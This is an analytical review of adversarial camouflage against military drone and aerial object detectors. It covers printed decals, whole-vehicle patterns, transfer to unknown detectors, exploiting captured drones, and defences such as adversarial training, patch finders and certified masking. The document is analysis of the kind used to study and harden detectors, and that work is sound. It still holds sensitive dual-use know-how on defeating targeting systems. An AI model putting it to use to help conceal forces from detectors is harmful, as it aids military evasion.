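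The assumption is doubtful because consecutive frames are almost the same picture. In video shot at 30 frames per second, a vehicle moving at 16 kilometres an hour travels only 15 centimetres between frames. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used video of vehicles at about that speed and frame rate in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, and trained their detector on only every fifteenth frame because neighbouring frames added nothing new. Shrestha and colleagues found some direct evidence of clustering when they photographed printed decals on model vehicles. The decal barely changed the detector's confidence from six of the seven camera positions, but lowered it by an average of 0.15 from the other.

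In a simple model of clustering, frames succeed or fail together in groups of $m$, which makes the average wait $m$ times as long.

| Frames in a group | Length of a group | Average wait for a detection | Chance of staying hidden for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/30 second | 3.3 seconds | 0.01% |
| 15 | half a second | 50 seconds | 55% |
| 300 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 97% |

In every row the detector finds the vehicle in 1 percent of frames, but the detections are spread differently over time. Clustering them helps a vehicle that a drone sees once, for half a minute. It helps much less against a drone that circles for hours, because the detections eventually arrive in a run, and 300 in a row are hard to dismiss as false alarms, even though a single one looks like one.

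Failures can also cluster by angle. In simulation, Liang and colleagues' camouflage hid the car completely at elevations of 15 degrees and above, but not from ground level. A drone that stayed at those elevations could circle the car indefinitely without detecting it, whatever its frame rate. It would have to view the car from a lower angle to find it. Zhang and colleagues' point that the hiding side can't control the viewing angle is therefore stronger than their calculation about frames.

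The assumed 99 percent success rate for the patch was also generous. The clothing that Yan and colleagues tested digitally against YOLOv8 reached 67 percent. At that rate, the average wait before a detection is only a second and a half, even if frames fail in half-second groups.

### Patches that give the vehicle away

A searching side could also run a second detector that looks for the patches themselves. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* by digitally adding patches to real satellite and drone photographs. He began with ten existing patches from Thys and colleagues' work on hiding people and Adhikari and colleagues' work on hiding aeroplanes. A detector trained to find them scored 0.999 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall at a single threshold.

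He then computed 24 new patches for cars, vans, trucks and buses, and made most of them partly transparent, hoping they would be harder to notice. The photographs came from VisDrone, a public collection in which the median labelled object is 34 pixels across, about as long as a car appears at 95 metres from the camera in the table above. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. But a second detector, trained on ten of the 24 patches, found the patches with an average F1 of 0.68, so they were easier to detect than the bare vehicles had been.

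Larger and more opaque patches hid the vehicles better but were also easier to find. Two black-and-white patches hid the vehicles well and were also hard to find. With one of them, the vehicle detector scored only 0.25 and the patch detector only 0.13. Van Etten suggests that the patch detector missed them because it had trained mostly on coloured patches. Colour can't be the whole explanation, because the patch detector scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on four other unfamiliar patches labelled as grey.

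The figure of 24 percent depends on a rather weak vehicle detector, which missed or mislabelled many uncovered vehicles. A better detector would narrow the gap or reverse it. The patches were also digital, so the test left out the effects of printing and camera blur. A printed patch too far away to disrupt the vehicle detector might also escape the patch detector, but it would not hide the vehicle.

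### Tanks and frigates

Van Lier and colleagues, at TNO, used footage of nine real vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a civilian pickup. Each vehicle drove in a circle at distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and the team used the visible-light and infrared footage up to 4,500 metres. They laid a faint digital pattern over the entire frame instead of putting one on the vehicles, and changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. An enemy would need access to the camera or its video stream to use this attack, and a copy of the detector to compute the pattern.

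A pattern computed on daytime infrared footage at 1,500 metres lowered mean average precision at the other distances from 55 to 7 percent. When the team shuffled the pattern's pixels, precision was 46 percent, so most of the effect came from how the pixels were arranged. The median reduction given in the abstract is above 95 percent, but the median of the results listed by distance is 90 percent.

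The attack also worked on vehicles that were not used to compute the patterns. The team computed patterns from footage of only the BMP-2 and a civilian SUV and tested them on the other seven vehicles. Mean average precision fell from 62 to 2 percent in daytime infrared, from 63 to 8 percent in infrared at night and from 70 to 19 percent in visible light. But a pattern made for one kind of camera worked poorly on another. The visible-light pattern reduced the daytime infrared score by only 7 percent.

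These results don't resolve RAND's objection about distance. The pattern enters the image after the lens, so it covers the same pixels whether the tank is one kilometre away or four, while paint on the tank would cover fewer pixels as the distance grew. At 4,500 metres the detector scored only 10 percent before the attack, so the attack could not have lowered its score by much.

In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) inserted computed patterns into photographs of frigates, slightly blurring the edges to imitate paint. They wanted classifiers to mistake a frigate for a civilian ship, and did not try to hide it from detectors. Checkerboards and pieces of cruise-ship photographs inserted in the same places did not fool the classifiers.

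Løkken and colleagues computed a pattern against a classifier trained to tell frigates from cruise ships, and it fooled that classifier in five of six test photographs. The same pattern fooled none of the three classifiers trained on a wider range of military and civilian ships. The team then computed a pattern against four classifiers at once, and each misclassified at least two of the six frigates as civilian ships. They did not test that pattern on a fifth classifier. With six photographs, one changed answer moves the success rate by 17 percentage points, and the team calls its results on transfer between classifiers "somewhat inconclusive".

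In earlier work, the group had found that its patterns withstood added noise better than a loss of resolution or contrast. Distance and haze reduce both, so this finding is consistent with the desert trial. Ships have more room for a pattern than Jeeps do. Many frigates are longer than a football field, so a pattern of the size RAND thought absurd for a vehicle might fit on a hull.

### Printed patterns since 2025

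Several recent tests use scale models. This preserves the object's apparent size, because shrinking the object and its distance from the camera by the same factor leaves the number of pixels it covers unchanged. A 1:24 model photographed from one metre looks as large as a full-sized car from 24 metres. But the model can't reproduce the shine of full-sized paintwork, the haze between camera and target or the movement of a drone.

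Liang and colleagues printed their camouflage on 1:24 models of the Audi they had painted in simulation and photographed the models from all sides, at three elevations and three distances. The camouflage worked less well than in the simulator, and in both settings it was weakest from low angles. The detector's average precision fell with distance, but Liang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the detector itself getting worse at longer range, so the fall is poor evidence that the camouflage works from far away. In the simulator, where the unpainted car provides a comparison, the detector's score on the camouflaged car rose from 1.2 percent at 5 metres to 3.9 percent at 15 metres. The score was highest at noon, 5.3 percent, because strong light washed out the pattern. Bright sun was also one of the difficulties in the desert.

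Yan and colleagues printed their pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, and used a drone to film a real person wearing them outdoors from changing angles and distances. They report that the clothing worked against five detectors, although they computed the pattern on only one. This test is closer to military use than a photograph of a toy car. But their success rate is the share of frames in which the detector missed the person, including any in which it would have missed someone in ordinary clothes. The rate also doesn't show whether the misses came in long runs or were scattered among detections, which would determine how easily a drone could follow the person.

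In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues examined how printing affects an attack. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average 46 percent less vivid than those specified. They then computed two sets of decals with the same settings, one limited to colours their printer could produce and the other using an idealised set. The printable decals did better than the idealised ones against three of six ordinary segmentation networks, but worse against a network that takes text prompts and against two of four detectors.

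Which colours the decals used mattered more than how many. On one network, the team tried three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and vividness, but different hues. The decals succeeded in 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 percent of cases. The team could not explain why some hues worked better. An army limited to its standard paints would have to test whether they suit an attack.

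All these success rates came from a simulated city. The study compared each computed decal with an ordinary one of the same size, a control that many earlier papers lack. The four detectors missed 2.9 to 6.8 percent of vehicles with computed decals and 1.1 to 4.9 percent of vehicles with the ordinary decal. Much of the apparent success against detectors therefore came from having any decal on the roof. The computed patterns mattered much more against the segmentation networks, where the largest gain over the ordinary decal was 60 percentage points.

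Digital demonstrations look so strong partly because the attack can be tailored to a single picture. When the team computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 attacks succeeded against the segmentation network, but a single decal computed to work on every vehicle succeeded in 10 of the 24.

For the physical test, the team photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without printed decals, indoors and on a driveway. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, the detector found the vehicle every time. If the decals' true success rate is $p$, the chance of all 21 attempts failing is $(1-p)^{21}$. This drops below 5 percent when $p$ exceeds 13.3 percent, which the team gives as the upper limit on the success rate. The simulated rate for similar views was 12.1 percent, so the test can't show that the real decals did worse than the simulated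 ones.

That limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If attacks photographed from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to seven trials than to 21, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 35 percent. The only success came in one of the closest photographs, which the team left out of the calculation because the equivalent height was below the simulated range. The researchers stress that their limit applies to these models, not to full-sized vehicles outdoors.

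At least one full-sized test has succeeded. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du and colleagues, who put patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack carried over to the physical world. But they also cite Woo and Lee, who found a large gap between digital and physical results for vehicles seen from the air.

### Low-flying attack drones

RAND's objection about distance is much weaker for a drone that searches from a low height. The strong simulated results of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with the desert trial, because they come from the same short distances at which RAND's patches had some effect. In the simulations by Liang and colleagues and by Lou and colleagues, the camera was never more than 20 metres from the car. An attack drone has to come that close to its target, which a surveillance aircraft would rarely do.

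A small attack drone may also lack the other protections that Zhang and colleagues describe, such as a radar, several detectors for different magnifications and an analyst. It needs a compact, low-power detector, and Hartnett and colleagues did not test any. Its straight approach also keeps the viewing angle nearly constant, so its misses are likely to cluster. The estimate of one detection every 3.3 seconds is therefore least reliable for this kind of drone.

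The decal's effect then depends largely on when the drone chooses its target. The Ukrainian user gave Radio Svoboda a range of one kilometre. At that distance, a car is only three pixels long with the lens in the table, so the drone would need a longer lens. A lens with ten times the focal length would make the car 32 pixels long and a two-metre decal 14 pixels wide, too few to show much of the decal's pattern. The drone could therefore lock on before the decal had any effect.

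After that, the decal could help only if the drone kept using its detector to steer. If the software instead follows the vehicle by matching each frame to the previous one, a pattern designed to fool a detector may do nothing. With the longer lens, the decal would be as clear at 300 metres as it is at 30 metres with the short one. A drone steered by its detector at 100 kilometres an hour would then be 11 seconds from impact, which might be enough time for it to lose the target and miss. With the short lens, it would be one second away and would probably hit the vehicle anyway.

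The attacks' success also depends on the camera's angle. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the roof decal never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical, so it would not protect a vehicle from a drone coming in low. Camouflage on the whole vehicle would still be visible from that angle, but the uncovered tyres also helped the detector most there.

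## How much must the hiding side know about the detector?

In the desert trial, RAND's team had the weights of all three detectors and used them to compute its patches. An army at war has to use a public substitute, because its opponent's detector is normally secret. An open paper is therefore enough by itself only if a pattern computed on the substitute also fools the real detector. Otherwise the army also needs spies, captured equipment or a lucky guess.

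Transfer is possible because detectors trained for the same job rely on some of the same visual cues. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much two detectors have in common by comparing their gradients for the same picture:

$$S(D_a,D_b)=\frac{\langle g_a,\,g_b\rangle}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

Here $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of detectors $D_a$ and $D_b$. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a pattern has two adjustable points, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the substitute and (0.6, 0.8) for the target. The similarity is 0.6, so a small change to the first point that lowers the substitute's confidence by one unit lowers the target's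 by 0.6. If the similarity were zero, the change would not affect the target's confidence, and if it were negative, the change would raise it.

### RAND's five attackers

Zhang and colleagues tested how much each piece of knowledge helps Red, the hiding side in their study. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs in ten classes, until it labelled 73 percent of them correctly. They then attacked it several times with the fast method that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, giving Red a different amount of knowledge each time. When Red didn't have the classifier's weights, it trained a substitute classifier and computed the attack on that.

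| What Red knew | Accuracy under attack | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

The hiding side, Red, did 85 percent as much damage with no knowledge of the detector as with complete knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also blurred Red's training pictures to imitate an army with a different camera, which reduced the damage by only another two points. They judged that even an accuracy of 18 percent would disrupt the searching side's operations.

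This was an easy case for the attacker, though. CIFAR-10 pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the attack could change every pixel, with a fresh calculation for each picture. An attacker using paint has none of these advantages. Red's guess about the architecture was also close, though wrong. Both classifiers were the same type of network, but the real one had 64 hidden layers and Red's had 32.

The simple attack probably made the gap between full knowledge and none look smaller than it is. Random guessing on ten classes is right 10 percent of the time, so all five attacks left the classifier close to guessing. A stronger method would probably have pushed accuracy under the full-knowledge attack nearer to zero. The one-point difference between knowing the data and knowing the architecture is too small to show which helps the attacker more. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary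 from case to case and recommend that the Defense Department repeat the experiment on the models it uses.

### How far recent camouflage transfers

Liang and colleagues used YOLOv3 to compute their car camouflage and also tested it in the simulator on five other detectors. Two of these, DETR and PVT, are transformers, a newer kind of network that compares each part of an image with all the others. Convolutional networks, the older kind, slide small filters across the image. The table gives average precision in percent and includes a 2022 camouflage for comparison.

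| Detector | Unpainted car | 2022 camouflage | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used to compute the new pattern) | 90.2 | 52.6 | 2.2 |
| DETR (transformer) | 97.6 | 57.0 | 6.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| YOLOX | 95.3 | 73.4 | 22.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 | 71.3 | 28.1 |
| PVT (transformer) | 90.4 | 55.0 | 28.3 |

The new pattern was somewhat weaker against every unfamiliar detector but still cut each one's score by more than two thirds. A different architecture did not reliably protect a detector, since the two transformers were the most and least affected of the five. But all six detectors were trained on COCO, a public set of photographs. In RAND's terms, the attacker knew the training data but not the architecture. A detector trained on drone footage of tanks would differ in both training data and architecture.

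Liu and colleagues, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, computed one camouflage against four detectors at once. They started with the two whose gradients were least alike, then added others one at a time, each time choosing the detector least like those already chosen. In simulation, the camouflage succeeded 82 percent of the time against other convolutional detectors and 80 percent against other transformers. On a 1:18 model car, the rates were 73 and 71 percent. The variety of the detectors mattered more than their number, since a pair of near-identical detectors gave far worse transfer than a mixed pair, and a fifth detector added almost nothing.

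Those success rates are probably too high for a truly secret detector. Before choosing four detectors, the team compared the gradients of every detector in its pool, including the ones it later treated as unknown. An army can't include its enemy's detector in that comparison. One of the "unknown" detectors, Swin-S, is also a larger version of Swin-T, which the team used to compute the pattern. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports good transfer from patches computed on two detectors together, so the approach doesn't depend on one team's choices.

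Camouflage designed to defeat one detector can also fool general-purpose AI models. Fang and colleagues repainted cars in aerial photographs to defeat Faster R-CNN, then showed the pictures to multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The models' accuracy at telling whether a vehicle was present fell from 96 to 11 percent. On the same kind of pictures, the average precision of YOLOv8, another detector, fell from 95 to 19 percent. Some of these drops may be due to ordinary concealment, because the method makes a car look like the ground or the trees, and the transfer test compared the repainted cars only with unaltered ones.

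The Fraunhofer group's comparison with random splinter patterns gives a cleaner estimate. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* reports that the computed shapes lowered average precision by more than half on the version of YOLO used to compute them, and by a mean of 37 percent across several versions. Because all of these detectors belong to one family, the test provides little evidence of how well the shapes would work against a different design.

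### Old patches on new detectors

An army in a hurry might copy a pattern from a published paper. Quaranta tried this in a 2025 master's thesis from Turin, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, using ten patches by Brown, Thys, Adhikari and their colleagues. He pasted them onto pictures of flying drones and ran three newer versions of YOLO that he had trained to find drones. The strongest patch lowered mean average precision by 23 points on one YOLOv5 model but by only 3 on a YOLOv10 model. When he tiled the same patch over the whole drone, one YOLOv8 model did 4 points better than before. Quaranta suspects that the patch's bright red made the drone stand out. This was a hard test because the patches' designers meant them for people, parked aeroplanes and tabletop objects, but a copied pattern would often face the same mismatch in war.

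Quaranta then computed a patch of his own on YOLOv5.

| Detector | Fall with one patch | Fall with the patch tiled over the drone |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (used to compute the patch) | 63 points | 30 points |
| YOLOv8 | 0.5 points | 26 points |
| YOLOv10 | 7 points | 25 points |

All three detectors had trained on the same pictures, so even an attacker who knew the training data could do almost nothing to YOLOv8 with a single patch made for the wrong version of YOLO. That result is far from RAND's 57 points. Tiling halved the effect on the known detector but greatly increased it on the others. The choice of pattern mattered too, because the old published patches changed the scores by only about 5 points when he tiled them. An army that doesn't know which detector it faces would do better to cover the vehicle than to use one patch.

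Patterns computed on older detectors have also failed to hide people. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) used 41 photographs of people in adversarial T-shirts with such patterns. They tested six current detectors and five small vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request and reply with the coordinates of a box. Each of the eleven found between 95 and 100 percent of the wearers.

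Newer patches could fool the newer models. The team used full access to each model to compute a new patch for it, then pasted the patch onto the pictures digitally. The detectors failed on 18 to 78 percent of images and the vision-language models on 9 to 58 percent. The team did not test whether a patch made for one model worked on another. It also counted a box drawn around the patch as a failure, although such a box would still guide a drone to the person.

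### What the papers leave out

The hiding side can't learn from a published paper which pictures its opponent's detector was trained on. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Ukrainian companies can collect training data during their battlefield operations and from social media. The military can also select pictures from the defence ministry's dataset and let companies train on them in a protected environment. Russia can download the social media pictures too, but it would have to steal the rest.

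The hiding side may also not know what sensor the detector uses. RAND's blurring experiment suggests that a modest difference in sharpness matters little, but van Lier and colleagues' visible-light pattern hardly affected a detector that used infrared, so the kind of camera matters a lot.

The hiding side also doesn't know the confidence threshold. Liu and colleagues count a car as hidden when the detector's confidence falls below 50 percent, so an operator who set the threshold at 30 percent would still detect some of those cars. Quaranta likewise found that his patterns succeeded more often at higher thresholds. With a vision-language model, the hiding side would also have to guess the wording of the operator's request, which affects how often the model fails. Liang, Luo and Yuan kept one patch fixed and rephrased the request, and MiniCPM-V's failure rate rose from 9 to 43 percent. A different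 wording cut LFM2.5-VL's failure rate from 14 to 2 percent.

Feedback from the detector may be the hardest thing to replace. In the laboratory, the computer gets the detector's output in every round, but an army whose truck survives the day may not know whether the pattern fooled a detector or no drone came. If enemy drones hit 20 percent of ordinary trucks in a month and a pattern halved that, the army would need about 200 trucks with the pattern and 200 without it to be reasonably sure of noticing the difference by the usual statistical standards. The enemy might also change its detector before the army had its result.

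### Captured drones and public detectors

A captured drone could fill several of these gaps. It contains the camera and, if the software is readable, the weights and the threshold. The hiding side could then photograph its own vehicles and run the captured detector on the pictures to get feedback that isn't available on the battlefield.

Both sides in Ukraine have drones to examine. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) describes the V2U, which searches for and selects targets by itself. Ukrainian defence intelligence found that its computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* covers 705 AI-related components from recovered Russian systems, most of them ordinary commercial electronics. A laboratory could therefore buy the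 same processor and run recovered software on it.

It would also learn which objects the detector recognises. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* suggests that such a drone can readily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers but would struggle with the civilian vehicles that both armies use for transport. Computing a pattern for a van is of little use if the detector has no class for vans.

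Capturing a drone in usable condition takes some luck. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian attack drone with automatic final guidance that Ukrainian jamming brought down in the Kherson region. It survived because its operator had forgotten to arm the fuse meant to destroy it when it fell. Even if the computer is intact, its storage may be encrypted, and identifying its chips does not reveal the model's weights. The unencrypted software that Ukrainian investigators found in 2026 is stronger evidence that capture can expose a model.

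A captured model also becomes outdated when the detector is retrained, and CSIS notes that the small models on Ukrainian drones can be retrained quickly as conditions change. But a retrained detector usually keeps its architecture and much of its data, so the old copy should remain a good substitute for the new one. This case resembles the second row of RAND's first table, where the attack lost only two points compared with full knowledge.

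If an army builds its detector on a public model from the YOLO family, its opponent can download the same architecture, and perhaps the same starting weights, without capturing a detector. Kot's paper from Kyiv Polytechnic, *Computer Vision for UAV-Based Reconnaissance Under Conditions of Modern Warfare*, proposes YOLO-type detectors for finding vehicles, fortifications, artillery and troops from drones. It is a research proposal and doesn't show that any weapon in service runs YOLO. Knowing the family might not be enough, since Quaranta's single patch barely transferred from YOLOv5 to YOLOv8.

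### Keeping a method secret and keeping a model secret

The method for computing a pattern is public, and a rival can apply it to any detector it obtains. But the detector's owner decides who sees the model's weights and training data, and can replace the model if it is stolen. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise the searching side to protect its training data and the details of its design.

Their experiments suggest that keeping replacement classifiers ready makes the one in use less accurate under attack. They split the CIFAR-10 pictures into three parts and trained a separate classifier on each, so that one could be used and the others kept in reserve. Under a black-box attack, these classifiers were right 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for one trained on all the pictures. If the attacker had stolen that classifier, its accuracy fell to 8 percent. Switching to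 a reserve classifier after a theft would thus recover 2 to 4 points, but splitting the data would lower accuracy by 6 to 8 points until a theft occurred. Retraining a different architecture on all the data would do better on these figures, since a classifier was still right 16 percent of the time when the attacker knew only its training data.

In another test, scrambling the pixels in a secret order before classification made attacks much less effective however much Red knew about the model, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percent even without an attack. The secret order works like a cipher key, which can protect a message even when everyone knows how the cipher works. But a drone would have to carry the key and could lose it along with the model's weights.

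Keeping an ordinary detector's weights secret gives the searching side little protection, because a pattern computed with different weights often still works. The hiding side gets even less protection from keeping its finished pattern secret, because any enemy camera that gets close enough can record the pattern once it is on a vehicle. The searching side can then add the pictures to its training data.

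## What does the research teach about making detectors harder to fool?

The simplest defence is to add pictures of the enemy's trick to the detector's training data. RAND's team tried this on radar images, where the trick was a cheap metal reflector.

### Training on attacked images

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture from many pulses sent from a moving aircraft. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in such pictures, and it reached a mean average precision of 57 percent. They then simulated a corner reflector on the middle of each vehicle. A corner reflector has three faces that send a radar pulse back to its source, so one only a foot wide shows up as a large bright spot. The detector's score fell to 32 percent, though reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector, it scored 56 percent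 on vehicles with reflectors.

That recovery shows only that the detector learned to handle one device in one position. It may have learned to detect a vehicle with a bright spot in the middle. That would not help if the hiding side moved the reflector, added several or built a bigger one. Zhang and colleagues expected a large enough reflector to obscure a whole scene, but did not test this. They still consider reflectors a poor way to hide, because ordinary software can detect the bright spots and the searching side can send a camera to look.

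The general method is called adversarial training, and its goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; \ell\big(F_\theta(x \oplus T),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $x \oplus T$ is a picture with pattern $T$ added, $y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ measures the detector's error, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all patterns the hiding side could use. For each picture, the inner part searches for the pattern that causes the largest error with the detector's current weights, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Retraining on a single known pattern replaces this search with one fixed $T$, so the detector's error on every other pattern could stay the same or rise.

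*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tested repeated rounds of attack and defense on YOLOv10. In each round, the experimenters computed a patch against the current detector, then retrained the detector on that patch. Detectors from later rounds did better than those from earlier rounds, so the retraining had some general value. But later patches also did more damage than the first ones, and a retrained detector facing a patch from a later round recovered only part of the lost performance. The side that adapted last had the advantage, so the speed of retraining matters in a war.

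Adversarial training also works better in combination with other methods. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) adds a step that separates an image into coarser and finer detail. With this step, the average precision of RF-DETR, a recent transformer detector, rose from 72.7 to 89.2 percent against a patch attack called AdvPatch. That is among the best recent scores, but it covers a single attack. In a separate test on classifiers, with patches covering 10 percent of each image, the combination beat adversarial training alone for every class the attackers tried to imitate.

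### Finding patches and removing them

A second family of defences looks for the patch, blanks it out and gives the cleaned picture to an ordinary detector. Each method depends on something published attacks have revealed about patches. LGS, from 2019, smooths areas where neighbouring pixels change sharply, on the assumption that these changes are sharper in a patch than in a natural scene. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on examples of patches. NutNet relies on statistical differences between patches and clean images.

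In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared eleven defences under the same conditions. They used 13 published attacks to compute 94 types of patch against 11 detectors, and pasted the patches onto photographs of people. The table gives average precision in percent for some of the defences. The lowest score is the worst result for any combination of attack and detector.

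| Defence | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The best three defenses recover most of the detection performance lost to the patches, but their speeds differ greatly. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds per image, or about 14 images a second. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which might suit an analyst studying satellite photographs but is too slow for a drone on its final approach.

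Zheng and colleagues also used a phone to photograph 30 types of printed patch from 3 to 9 metres away. Defences that had done well on digital patches generally did well on printed ones, except PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. All the defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight on.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet was better at restoring the detector's performance. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise against judging a defence by how well it finds patches. That is sound advice for self-driving cars, which must detect a pedestrian behind a patch. For a military searcher, finding the patch can be enough, since few things in a field other than a target would carry an adversarial patch. The more accurate patch finder may therefore be the better tool for that user, as Van Etten's experiment with a patch detector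 suggested.

Patches that look natural are harder for defences to find. Most defences improved the detector's score only slightly against two attacks that produce such patches, but these patches also did less damage to begin with, leaving average precision above 70 percent with no defence. Defences find large patches more easily, but blanking them out leaves less of the person for the detector to recognise. If adversarial camouflage covered a whole vehicle, blanking it out would hide the vehicle from the detector.

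### Does training on known patches help against new ones?

Zheng and colleagues retrained three of the patch finders on their collection, then tested them on two attacks left out of the training, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt.

| Attacks | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Five attacks in the training data | 68% | 78% |
| Two attacks left out | 28% | 57% |

The defences improved about three times as much on unfamiliar attacks as on familiar ones, partly because they had scored so low on the unfamiliar ones to begin with. This is good evidence that published attacks can be used to harden detectors. The defences learned something about patches in general from examples of many different patches, but RAND's radar detector could not generalise in this way from a single reflector in the middle of a vehicle.

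The gain was uneven, though. SAC's score against AdvCloak rose from 4 to 71 percent, but another defence, Ad-YOLO, improved only from 18 to 22 percent. The two unfamiliar attacks were also older designs, and nobody had recomputed the patches to beat the retrained defences. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still lists unfamiliar patches and unfamiliar image noise as weaknesses of current defences, and says a shortage of patch collections is holding the field back. The collection that Zheng and colleagues published, which any army can download, has 94,000 images, against about 1,000 in an earlier one called APRICOT.

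### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a particular object, whatever the pattern and however much the attacker knows. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) designed one, *ObjectSeeker*, that works with any ordinary detector. It relies on the fact that a patch can affect the detector only while the patch is in the picture.

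ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across an image. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. This produces 120 partly blacked-out images. If a truck has a patch on its left door, blacking out everything to the left of a line just to the right of the patch hides the patch but leaves the right half of the truck visible. The remaining pixels are clean, so the detector will report the truck if it can recognise it from that half.

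The detector will also report the same uncovered truck in many of the masked images. ObjectSeeker therefore drops a masked-image box as a duplicate if more than 60 percent of it lies inside a full-image box of the same class. It merges the remaining boxes and adds them to the output.

An attacker who knows this could use the patch to create a false box in the full image, hoping that ObjectSeeker will drop the good box as its duplicate. The proof deals with that possibility. Let $b_m$ be the box from the clean masked image, $b$ the box the object really occupies, and $\tau$ the 60 percent threshold. Some box in the final output must then cover more than this share of the object:

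$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|}$$

The vertical bars mean area, and $b_m \setminus b$ is the part of the masked-image box that lies outside the object. If the truck fills 4,000 pixels and the masked-image box has 2,500 pixels, 100 of them outside the truck, the result is (0.6 × 2,500 − 100) / 4,000, or 35 percent. The operator sees a box covering at least that much of the truck whether or not ObjectSeeker keeps the masked-image box. If ObjectSeeker keeps it, that box covers 60 percent of the truck. ObjectSeeker drops it only if a full-image box contains at least 1,500 of its pixels, and at least 1,400 of those are on the truck.

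To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues repeat this calculation for every possible patch position. They report certified recall, the percentage of all objects that pass at every position. The table gives their results for a detector based on the Swin transformer and a square patch covering 1 percent of the image. VOC, like COCO, is a public collection of photographs.

| Where the patch is | VOC | COCO |
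|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 68.0% | 34.9% |
| Close to the object | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| On the object | 22.5% | 11.7% |

On unattacked images, the defence lowered average precision only slightly, from 93.9 to 92.6 percent on VOC and from 69.6 to 68.9 percent on COCO. It needs much more computing, because the detector has to run 121 times for each image. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames a second on VOC with further optimisation and eight graphics cards, more than a small drone can carry.

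The guarantee is weakest for patches on the target, which is usually where a military searcher has to worry about them. At the settings used for VOC, the detector found 80 percent of objects in unattacked images, and the certificate covered little more than a quarter of those objects. These figures count an object as found if the final box touches any part of it. In a test of a different detector on 200 images, certified recall was only 5.1 percent for two smaller patches on the object with the same total area as the single patch. No guarantee is possible for camouflage that covers the whole object, because every mask that removes the camouflage also removes the object.

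The small size of objects in aerial pictures creates another problem. In a video frame 1,920 pixels wide, ObjectSeeker's 30 vertical lines would be about 62 pixels apart. The median labelled object in Van Etten's drone photographs was 34 pixels across, so a car of that size could easily fall between two lines, and every vertical split would then hide either all or none of it. The searching side could use more lines or cut the frame into tiles, but either would require running the detector many more times.

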